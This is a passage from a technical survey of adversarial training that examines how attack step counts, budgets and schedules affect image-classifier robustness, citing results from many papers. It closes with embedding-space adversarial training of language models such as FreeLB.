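| Attacked only, 30 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Attacked only, 10 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 41.1% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Attacked only, 5 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 50.5% | 40.7% | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| Clean and attacked, 30 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
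| Clean and attacked, 10 | 78.4% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Clean and attacked, 5 | 78.6% | 41.5% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean and attacked, logit pairing, 10 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 22.4% | 7.3% | 3.3% |

Testing with only a ten-step attack would have led to choosing the wrong network. The most accurate network in the table under ten steps was trained on both clean and attacked images, using a ten-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images is also twelve points higher than that of its counterpart trained only on attacked images. Under 2,000 steps, however, its accuracy is 3.2%, compared with 36.8% for its counterpart. Among the networks trained only on attacked images, the five-step network ranks first and the 30-step network last under ten steps, but their order is reversed under 2,000 steps.

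Doubling the number of steps is a common check for a weak evaluation attack, but it can also fail. For the ten-step network with logit pairing, going from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which looks like convergence, but going on to 100 steps lowered it by another 25 points. This may be partly because the short attacks could not move pixels far enough. If they also used steps of 1, ten steps could move a pixel by only 10 levels in an allowed range 32 levels wide. That would not explain why accuracy kept falling, from 22.4% at 100 steps to 3.3% at 2,000, since 100 steps are enough to cross the range three times.

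A sounder test increases the steps by a large factor each time, adds restarts, and stops only when accuracy has levelled off. The accuracy of the network trained on attacked images with 30 steps had nearly levelled off, falling 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps. Its counterpart trained on mixed batches lost 5.7 points over the same range, so its true accuracy under attack is probably below 20.9%. The evaluation used no restarts, and adding them might have lowered all these accuracies further.

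Levelling off is necessary but not sufficient, because an attack also stops improving when the gradient vanishes. The evaluator should next run AutoAttack, which does not rely on gradients alone. The long PGD run is still useful, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks take 100 steps and some of the networks above lost a lot of accuracy only after that. AutoAttack's adaptive step size might have found the same failures in fewer steps, but nobody has reported AutoAttack results for these networks.

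Observing the loss during an attack can't replace measuring accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Two networks trained with different budgets had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, but substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them better.

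The check that Wong and colleagues designed to run during one-step training needs a much longer attack when training uses several steps. A 100-step attack would have been enough for the five-step network trained on mixed batches, since it cut accuracy to 0.2%. Running that attack on 500 training images after each epoch would add less than 1% to the computation needed for five-step training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

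### Limits on the sum of pixel changes

Training with several steps can also fail when the batch contains no clean images. The clearest example uses an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ1 budget is 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This allows an attacker to change 12 pixel values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by about 1/255 each.

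An ℓ1 attack therefore needs a rule for how many pixel values to change. A pixel cannot become darker than black or brighter than white, so the attack cannot use its whole budget on the value with the largest gradient, which would otherwise be the best step if the loss were linear. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step within this limit. The step moves the value with the largest gradient as far as possible, then the value with the next largest, until the budget runs out. On an image of random pixels, each value can move by half the range on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to change about 25 values.

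Most ℓ1 attacks use a simpler rule. At each step, SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, changes the 1% of pixel values with the largest gradients (about 31 values on CIFAR-10) by equal amounts. Croce and Hein trained a network with ten steps of SLIDE and tested it throughout training with 100 steps of an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD. At first, the network withstood both attacks. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under the stronger attack fell close to zero on both training and test images, but it remained very robust to SLIDE.

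This looks just like the collapse in one-step training, but the training attack had ten steps. Together, the steps were probably also long enough to cross the allowed set, in which no two points are more than 24 apart. With the step size Croce and Hein give for SLIDE in their evaluations, 3.06, ten steps add up to 30.6.

Others had encountered the same problem. According to Croce and Hein, Maini and colleagues (2020) found severe gradient masking and less than 8% robust accuracy after ℓ1 training with PGD. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed that networks overfit when SLIDE always changes the same share of pixels, and recommended choosing the share at random and using 20 steps.

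Croce and Hein avoided the collapse by training with ten steps of their own attack, which starts by changing many pixel values at once and then adjusts how many it changes based on the best perturbation found so far. The resulting network had 87.1% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack was 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network they tested. Since both attacks had ten steps, the kind of perturbation must have made the difference.

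Croce and Hein's tentative explanation is that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of pixels, so the network is never trained on the rest of the allowed set. This can't be the whole explanation, because SLIDE with a fixed share of 5% also prevented the collapse. Its final robust accuracy was only about 50%, which they attribute to the weaker training attack. Changing more pixels at each step seems to be what prevents the collapse, while adapting the number makes the attack stronger.

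Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. In their analysis, attacks that change only the pixels with the largest gradients are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, so the network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser ones. They also report that ℓ1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than training with a limit on the change to each pixel.

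Their remedy is a single step that changes every pixel in proportion to its gradient:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\Big)$$

Π again returns the perturbation to the allowed set, but during training this set is twice as large as in the evaluation. On CIFAR-10, the method had 50.27% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.67 hours of training. When training used the smaller set from the evaluation, robust accuracy was only 38.15%. One-step training with an ordinary random start had 36.29%, and training with the multi-step Auto-PGD had 55.77% after 2.58 hours. Jiang and colleagues confirm that sparse steps are a risk, and their results also show that a multi-step attack adds about five points of robust accuracy when training is stable.

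The choice of pixels matters even more when the budget limits how many may change. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) traces catastrophic overfitting in that setting to one-step attacks that perturb the wrong pixels. Remedies developed for other kinds of budget did not adequately solve it.

Even a network trained with a good attack may be slightly less robust to other attacks. The network that Croce and Hein trained with Auto-PGD had 59.7% robust accuracy under a combination of five other attacks, slightly below its 60.3% under AutoAttack. They suspect that the network overfitted slightly to Auto-PGD, which is also part of AutoAttack. The difference is only six of 1,000 test images, but it is a reason to include unrelated attacks in an evaluation.

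### Two or three steps in large ImageNet training

Recent large-scale training on ImageNet uses very short attacks and still gives high accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses two steps of Auto-PGD by default. AdvXL, the training method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses two or three steps. The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4, a quarter of the one Xie and Yuille used.

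| Work | Network | Training images | Attack steps | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, modified | ImageNet | 2 | 50.2% |
| Singh and colleagues | larger models | ImageNet | 2 | 56.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 2/3 | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 2/3 | 71.0% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, ViT stands for vision transformer, and DataComp-1B is a collection of about a billion images from the web.

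Singh and colleagues got most of their gains from parts of training other than the attack. In their step-by-step comparison, the modified ConvNeXt-T had 37.6% robust accuracy after 50 epochs of training from random weights. Starting from a normally trained network raised this to 42.2%, heavy data augmentation raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 epochs raised it to 49.5%. The attack had two steps throughout, so the comparison doesn't measure what a longer attack would have added.

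AdvXL saves compute by training first on small images and then briefly on larger ones. The 71.0% network has about a billion weights. It processed 5.12 billion images at a width of 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. The results list gives the number of attack steps as "2/3", which probably means two steps in the first stage and three in the later ones. If so, and if compute is proportional to pixels, the third step added only about 2% to the total, because the first stage accounts for about 93% of all the pixels processed. Ten steps throughout would have taken more than three times as much compute.

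Such short attacks probably work mainly because the budget is small. By the second-order expansion, the ratio of the curvature term to the linear term of the loss is a quarter as large at a budget of 4 as at 16, so the first gradient remains a better guide to the whole allowed set. In earlier ImageNet experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and by de Jorge and colleagues, even one-step training did not collapse at a budget of 4, which is consistent with this explanation.

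Two steps are also enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 4, that range is 8 levels wide for each pixel. Auto-PGD normally starts with a step of twice the budget, here 8 levels, so the first step can move a pixel from any starting point to either limit. The second step can then correct some of the pixels that moved in the wrong direction.

The network architecture may also help. ConvNeXt and vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately, so the mixing of statistics that Xie and Yuille blamed for their failures cannot happen. Both architectures also use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, whose kink can make gradients change abruptly. Neither paper isolates these effects, and a network with layer normalization could still overfit to a weak attack in other ways.

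The AutoAttack results rule out a collapse like the one in Xie and Yuille's five-step networks, but not a modest loss. When Xie and Yuille trained on attacked images alone, going from five steps to 30 added 3.3 points at a budget of 16. The gain from a longer attack would probably be smaller at a budget of 4, although a two-step attack is also weaker to begin with than a five-step one. For AdvXL, each additional step in the first stage would increase the compute by about a third, and that compute could instead be used for a larger network or more images.

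## Cases where a stronger training attack does not help

A longer training attack does not always make the network more robust. It does not help if the shorter attack already finds perturbations that nearly maximize the loss. A longer attack can also find harder perturbations that the network cannot fit, or that it fits on the training images without becoming more robust on new ones.

Attacking the training images helps show why a stronger training attack did not help. If the shorter attack is already good enough, a longer one hardly raises the loss. If the network cannot fit the harder perturbations, its accuracy on attacked training images stays low. If the gain does not generalize, accuracy is high on attacked training images but much lower on attacked test images. Few papers report all these measurements, so the cause is often uncertain.

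### Stopping soon after the first misclassification

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use a version of PGD that checks the network's prediction before every step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. With τ = 2, an image that is first misclassified after three steps gets five steps in total. An image that is never misclassified gets all ten, the maximum in this experiment. Setting τ to 10 gives ordinary PGD-10.

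Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-layer convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, five times each for every τ from 0 to 10. The attack had a budget of 8 levels and started from the clean image, with steps of 0.007, or about 1.8 levels. On both networks, clean accuracy kept falling as τ grew. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off above about τ = 2, and they recommend choosing τ between 0 and 3.

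Images that the network classifies correctly throughout the attack get ten steps whatever τ is, so the sweep changes training only on images that the network already misclassifies. The plateau means that pushing those images further past the decision boundary added no measurable robustness, not that two or three steps are enough.

Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with FGSM, PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, and an attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss. The PGD attacks started at a random point and took steps of 0.003, or 0.77 levels. Ten such steps total less than 8 levels, so even if every step moved a pixel in the same direction, about half the pixels would not reach the limit. One hundred steps are enough to reach it, but all of these attacks follow gradients, and the sweep did not include AutoAttack.

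Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, did use AutoAttack to test networks trained this way. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 110 epochs and raised τ by one at each of two preset epochs.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD-10 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
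| τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Stopping early seems to raise clean accuracy by three to four points and lower robust accuracy by less than a point under PGD-10, but under AutoAttack the loss in robust accuracy is 1.9 to 2.6 points. The pattern is the same for all three schedules, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

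The plateau itself remains untested, since nobody has compared fixed values of τ such as 3 and 10 under AutoAttack. If τ started at zero, these networks spent most of their training at τ = 0 or 1, where robust accuracy was still rising in the original sweep. PGD did not detect a loss of one to two points in these networks, so robust accuracy could also vary by that much across a plateau measured mainly with PGD.

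Zhang and colleagues explain the plateau by arguing that a full-length attack pushes images so far into another class that the network can no longer separate the classes. In a test with two classes, they plotted the outputs of an inner layer of the small network. The classes mixed heavily when PGD ran for all 20 steps, but not when it stopped at the first misclassification. This would mean that the network fails to fit the harder images. That explains the falling clean accuracy well, but it explains robust accuracy less well, because robust accuracy levelled off at about the same τ on both networks, and a shortage of capacity should have hurt the small one sooner.

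### Measuring how close the attack is to a maximum

An attack's loss alone does not reveal how much further the loss could rise. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, therefore defined a criterion they call FOSC, for first-order stationary condition. For a perturbed image x′ = x + δ, with gradient g = ∇L(x′), it is

$$c(x')=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle z-x',\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle \delta,\,g\rangle$$

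The criterion is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at x′ predicts for any allowed point z. It is a sum over pixels, where a pixel with gradient gᵢ adds |gᵢ| times its remaining distance to the limit in the direction of the gradient. With a budget of 8 and a positive gradient, a pixel changed by +6 adds 2|gᵢ|, a pixel changed by −8 adds 16|gᵢ|, and a pixel changed by +8 adds nothing. The criterion is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the limit in the direction of its gradient.

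The criterion is also zero at a poor local maximum, so a small value does not prove that the attack has found the true maximum. It is also small wherever the gradient is tiny, so a network with vanishing gradients would have a value near zero even if no attack had made progress. Dividing c by ε‖g‖₁ would remove the effect of gradient size, but Wang and colleagues use the undivided value.

For an 8-layer network trained with PGD-10, Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by the criterion c. Groups with lower values had higher loss and lower accuracy, so c tracked the strength of the attack well. Wang and colleagues then trained networks with 10 to 40 attack steps of ε/6 and tested each against attacks of all these lengths. The networks were about equally robust and had similar distributions of c.

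This is the best evidence that extra steps can fail to help because the attack is already close to a maximum. Twelve steps of ε/6 can move a pixel across the whole allowed range. If the gradient never changed direction, ten steps would leave only a sixth of the pixels short of the limit. The result does not conflict with the small improvement Gowal and colleagues found between ten and sixteen steps, because a gain of half a point could easily go unnoticed in a visual comparison using a small network.

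The step size made a clearer difference. With 20 steps, training worked best with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 and worst with steps of ε/8, even though 20 steps of ε/8 are enough to cross the allowed range. The better step sizes also produced more criterion values near zero, while the distribution of losses was almost the same for all step sizes.

The number of steps at which training stops improving also depends on the data. *TAET* (2025) varied the step count on a long-tailed dataset, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Increasing the attack from five to ten steps raised AutoAttack accuracy from 19.77% to 31.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps, where an epoch took 208 seconds, compared with 85 at ten steps. Using 40 steps took 270 seconds per epoch and brought no further benefit. Some of the figures look unreliable,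 since the ten-step network has 60.22% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 40.64% under FGSM. Still, the gain from five to ten steps is far larger than the gains on standard CIFAR-10.

### Weak attacks early in training

In Wang and colleagues' training, the convergence criterion was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They concluded that the attack easily finds well-converged perturbations early in training, and that the network may overfit to them at that stage. Small gradients in a network that has learned little could produce the same pattern, because the criterion is not divided by the gradient's size and so shrinks with it.

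They tested their interpretation by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. Their plot shows that the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, but it gives no exact figures. The attack also converged better late in training. The share of training images with a criterion below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. The change saves about 14% of the computation by the K + 1 count.

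FGSM from the clean image is risky for a longer warm-up because training with it can collapse soon after epoch 20. Returning to PGD would probably repair the damage, but the repair would use some of the epochs left to finish training.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one. At epoch t, the attack on each image stops as soon as the criterion falls to

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

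On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the attack runs all ten steps only in the last 20 epochs. This schedule was compared with ordinary training and with a 2018 curriculum method by Cai and colleagues, which starts with clean images and gradually adds attack steps. The ordinary wide network in the table is the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
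|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD-10 throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | number of steps rises | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8 layers | criterion falls | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide | ordinary PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | number of steps rises | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide | criterion falls | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gradual schedule adds 2.4 points under PGD-20 on the small network and 2.9 on the wide one, but only 0.9 and 0.5 points under the Carlini-Wagner loss. The gain might be smaller still under AutoAttack. Simply raising the number of steps over time lowered the wide network's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 4.5 points.

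Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence bound. Let G be the average worst-case loss and δ the largest value of the criterion that the attack leaves. After T weight updates,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla G(\theta_t)\|_2^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2\kappa^2\delta}{\mu}$$

Here σ is the noise in the weight gradients, Δ is how far G starts above its minimum, β and κ measure how quickly the gradients change, and μ measures how strongly concave the loss is in the pixels. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not, so a poorly converged attack leaves a permanent error. The bound supports using a strong attack late in training, but it does not explain why a weak attack should help early on, since a larger δ only makes the bound worse. It also assumes that the loss has a single maximum within the allowed set, whereas Mądry and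 colleagues found many separate maxima.

Pang and colleagues later tested another way of weakening the attack early in training, raising the perturbation budget linearly from zero to 8 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, respectively, compared with 48.51% for the full budget from the start. This does not repeat the FGSM experiment, because it changes the budget rather than how well the attack converges. It does suggest that strong attacks early in training do little harm, even if they are unnecessary.

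Pang and colleagues also found that basic training settings can matter more than such schedules. A slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. The best weight decay in their experiments was five times the one Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments. The ordinary 8-layer network's low clean accuracy, 66.31%, is another reason to suspect that its training settings were poorly suited to the full-strength attack.

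### Networks that cannot fit the attacked images

Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD predicted a single class for every input, even though the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. They concluded that a robust decision boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates clean images, and so needs a larger network.

A constant prediction can be the best available solution to the min-max problem. If a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% whatever the image, its loss is ln 10, or 2.30, and no attack can change it. Suppose that a small network could instead learn to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 60% of the attacked images, but only 0.001 on the other 40%. Its average loss would be

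$$0.6\times 0.105+0.4\times 6.91=2.83$$

which is higher than 2.30, so training would favour the constant prediction. If a weaker attack succeeded on only 20% of the images, the average loss would be 1.47, and the network would do better to keep the classifier. The constant network would have the same accuracy on clean and attacked images, about 10%. It would be perfectly robust and useless.

In this example, the weaker attack lets the network learn something, but the classifier still fails on 40% of images against a strong attack. A larger network or a smaller budget would be a better remedy.

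Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they raised the training budget for an 18-layer residual network. They trained with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, or about 8 to 38 levels, and tested at 8 levels. With ordinary PGD-10 training, robust accuracy fell sharply once the training budget exceeded about 15 levels. Robust accuracy stayed higher when the attack stopped soon after the first misclassification, although with τ = 3 it also declined above about 23 levels.

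A wide network benefited from combining a larger training budget with early stopping. When Zhang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8 to 16, the network's accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 8 rose from 46.13% to 49.86%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.34% to 87.00%. The size of the gain under PGD-20 is uncertain because AutoAttack changed the comparison for other early-stopped networks.

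Network size alone does not determine where training fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 18-layer residual network, trained with ordinary PGD-10 at a budget of 16, stayed fairly robust to attacks with the same budget. The sharp fall in Zhang and colleagues' experiment probably also depends on their training settings, which included a low initial learning rate of 0.01.

All of these failures involve budgets that are large for the network or its training settings. Within a fixed budget, going from ten steps to twenty makes the training images only slightly harder, so it is less likely than a larger budget to make them too hard for the network to fit.

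### One step against seven at different evaluation budgets

Which training attack works better can also depend on the strength of the evaluation. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) compared training with one attack step and with seven under a Euclidean budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes rather than the largest change to any pixel.

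They trained 50-layer residual networks for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1.0, and on a version of ImageNet with broader classes with a budget of 3.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. On two graphics cards, CIFAR-10 training took 2.9 hours with one attack step and 9.1 hours with seven. They evaluated the networks over a range of budgets, using an attack with 20 steps and ten restarts. The one-step networks were more accurate at small evaluation budgets, and the seven-step networks were more accurate at large ones.

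The attacks differed in total step length as well as in the number of steps. The single step was 1.5 times the budget, while the seven steps added up to 2.5 times. Both attacks began at a random point. In an image with thousands of pixel values, such a point lies almost at the edge of the allowed set, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

If the budget is 1 and the gradient never changes direction, the perturbation after the single step has a component of 1.5 along the gradient and about 1 of random noise perpendicular to it, for a total length of √3.25, or 1.80. Projection shrinks the perturbation to a length of 1, which leaves 0.83 along the gradient. Seven steps of 0.357, with projection after each, give a final component of 0.98 along the gradient. The one-step attack therefore uses part of its budget on noise that does little to raise the loss.

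This alone could produce the crossover. One-step training would work like training with a budget about 15% smaller, and a smaller training budget usually gives higher accuracy on clean and lightly attacked images but lower accuracy under stronger attacks. Goodwin and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a seven-step network with a slightly smaller budget. If that network matched the one-step curve, any benefit of the seven steps at small budgets could also have come from changing the budget.

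The seven-step attack made the networks more robust to strong attacks, so training did not fail to find, fit or generalize from harder perturbations. A comparison at a single small evaluation budget would have missed this gain. Wang and Zhang compared two steps with seven only at the training budget, so their comparison could not show whether their networks had the same trade-off.

### More steps and robust overfitting

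*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes robust overfitting, a problem that appears late in adversarial training. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then declines. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting happens gradually and with multi-step attacks, and the network stays fairly robust.

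Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, measured robust overfitting on several datasets after 200 epochs of PGD training. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.51% at the best checkpoint to 42.31% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 81.61% to 84.67%. AutoAttack accuracy also fell from 51.94% to 45.87% with a wide network, and from 24.84% to 19.80% with the smaller network on CIFAR-100.

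In a run of 1,000 epochs, the network correctly classified 94.67% of the training images under PGD-10, so its lower accuracy on test images comes from poor generalization rather than a lack of capacity.

Wang and colleagues trace the decline in robust accuracy to the drop in the learning rate, which usually happens about halfway through training. Without the drop, robust accuracy did not decline. They collected attacked training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. The network still misclassified over 75% of these images much later if the learning rate stayed constant, but it classified most of them correctly after the learning rate dropped.

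They argue that it does this by memorizing misleading patterns. For example, if an attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training image of a dog, the network may learn after the drop to associate that pattern with dogs. An attacker can then make the network predict a dog by strengthening the same pattern in a test image of a cat. As this account implies, when the network had mistaken one class for another on training images, it became more likely to make the opposite mistake on test images.

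A stronger attack might prevent such memorization by finding perturbations that the network has not yet fitted. To test this, Wang and colleagues strengthened the attack after the learning rate dropped. They evaluated networks with averaged weights at a budget of 8. The first row of the table is their ordinary run, apparently the baseline for the others.

| Budget late in training | Steps of 2 | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Decline |
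|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| 10 | 12 | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% | 4.76 |
| 12 | 15 | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% | 3.33 |
| 14 | 17 | 73.92% | 50.28% | 48.53% | 1.75 |
| 16 | 20 | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% | 1.05 |

The stronger attacks reduced the decline from six points to one. But most of the improvement is in the final network, and keeping the best checkpoint would avoid much of the same loss. The best checkpoint improved by at most 1.1 points and got slightly worse at a budget of 16, while clean accuracy fell by 14 points.

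This experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the budget grew with it. The combined length of the steps was always about 2.4 or 2.5 times the budget. The longer attacks had a larger region to search, and the extra steps mainly let them cross it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the attack throughout training, from no attack to 25 steps with a budget of 20. Robust overfitting was worst at a budget of about 10 and milder at smaller and larger budgets, but the number of steps again changed with the budget.

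No published experiment appears to hold the budget fixed, vary only the number of steps, and report both the best and the final robust accuracy. Explanations of robust overfitting also lead to conflicting predictions about longer attacks. According to *On robust overfitting* (2023), one earlier account is that it comes from fitting training images with a high adversarial loss, and another is that it comes from fitting those with a low one. A longer attack raises the loss, so it should worsen the decline in robust accuracy if the first account is right and reduce it if the second is. *On robust overfitting* finds that the perturbed training data become harder to generalize from as the decline sets in.

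Extra steps alone would probably have less effect than a larger budget. In the 1,000-epoch run, PGD-10 at a budget of 8 fooled the final network on only about 5% of training images, while PGD-20 at a budget of 16 fooled it on 35%. On networks without gradient masking, taking more steps within the same budget usually raises the attack's success rate by only a few percentage points, so most of the training images would remain memorized.

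Goodwin and colleagues' training times offer a little indirect evidence. With both attacks, the networks reached their best robust accuracy well before the last epoch. On CIFAR-10, if all epochs took equally long, the best one-step checkpoints came at about epoch 70, and the best seven-step checkpoints at about epoch 65 in one run and 105 in another. The learning rate dropped every 50 epochs, so each peak followed a drop, as is usual. Seven steps did not prevent an early peak, but the paper does not give final robust accuracies, so we cannot tell which attack led to the larger decline. The sweep by Gowal and colleagues does not show this either, because they kept the best checkpoint of each network.

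Changing the learning rate worked better than strengthening the attack. Wang and colleagues kept the attack at ten steps and a budget of 8 but cut the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 instead of 10. The averaged network then had 50.81% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint and 50.58% at the end of training, with clean accuracy around 82%. Their full method, which also penalizes differences between the current and the averaged network, reached 51.22% at the end. Using an attack with 12 steps and a budget of 10 late in training, along with a slightly larger cut in the learning rate, raised this to 51.39% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

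## Step counts in adversarial training of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack cannot take small gradient steps through the text itself, because a token can only be replaced with another token, not changed slightly as a pixel can. But the model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and later layers turn the embeddings into further lists, called activations. Most training attacks on language models perturb embeddings or activations, where gradient steps and a budget work much as they do for images. The budget usually limits the perturbation's Euclidean length.

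At test time, an attacker normally has to write text. Training can also search for text directly, but the search takes a lot of computation. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains against a search that tests hundreds of token replacements at every step. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,570 forward and backward passes for five steps of this search, compared with 20 for ten gradient steps on embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also cites the computation needed for text search as a reason to perturb embeddings.

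Attacking embeddings takes less compute than attacking text, but it does not match the threat, which is an attacker who changes the text. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an embedding attack as strictly stronger than a text attack because it can make changes that no text can. This is true only if the budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of other tokens. A small region around one token's embedding will usually contain no other token, and perturbing existing embeddings cannot add words to a prompt. Even a perfect inner maximization would then not guarantee robustness to text attacks, so researchers have to test that separately.

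### Using every step of the attack

Zhu and colleagues wanted higher accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. They perturbed the embeddings while fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used for tasks such as classifying sentences.

Like free adversarial training, their method, FreeLB, gets the gradients for the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass. But instead of updating the weights after every pass, it averages the weight gradients from all K passes and then updates once:

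$$g=\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,X+\delta_t,y),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(\theta,X+\delta_t,y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\theta,X+\delta_t,y)\|}\Big)$$

Here X contains the embeddings of the whole input, and δ₀ is a random start. The method needs K passes per batch, one fewer than PGD-K, but the perturbation after the last step is not used in the weight update. With K = 2, the model therefore trains on a noisy input and on a point one gradient step away from it.

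The table gives the settings that worked best on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with RoBERTa's median scores over five runs.

| Task | Steps | Step size | Budget | Reach ÷ budget | Ordinary score | FreeLB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| QNLI | 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| QQP | 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
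| RTE | 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| MRPC | 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 3 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| STS-B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 92.4 | 92.7 |

The budget ε hardly constrains these attacks, and in practice it mostly sets the amount of noise in the random start. FreeLB draws each of the N values in δ₀ uniformly between −ε/√N and ε/√N, so for large N the start has a length of about ε/√3, or 0.58 of the budget. If the gradient steps all point the same way, at right angles to the start, none of the perturbations used in the weight update reaches the limit on any of the eight tasks. Zhu and colleagues remark that the random start can take a perturbation to the limit even when the steps alone are too short, but on MRPC the start and all three steps add up to at most 0.35, which is below the budget of 0.4.

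The FreeLB paper reports only the winning combinations from its search over the number of steps, K, so the effect of K is unknown. It also compares FreeLB with PGD at the same step count and step size, giving matched scores for three tasks. FreeLB led by 1.8 points on RTE and 0.6 on CoLA, and tied with PGD on MRPC. On GLUE's test server, FreeLB raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and an ensemble of RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8.

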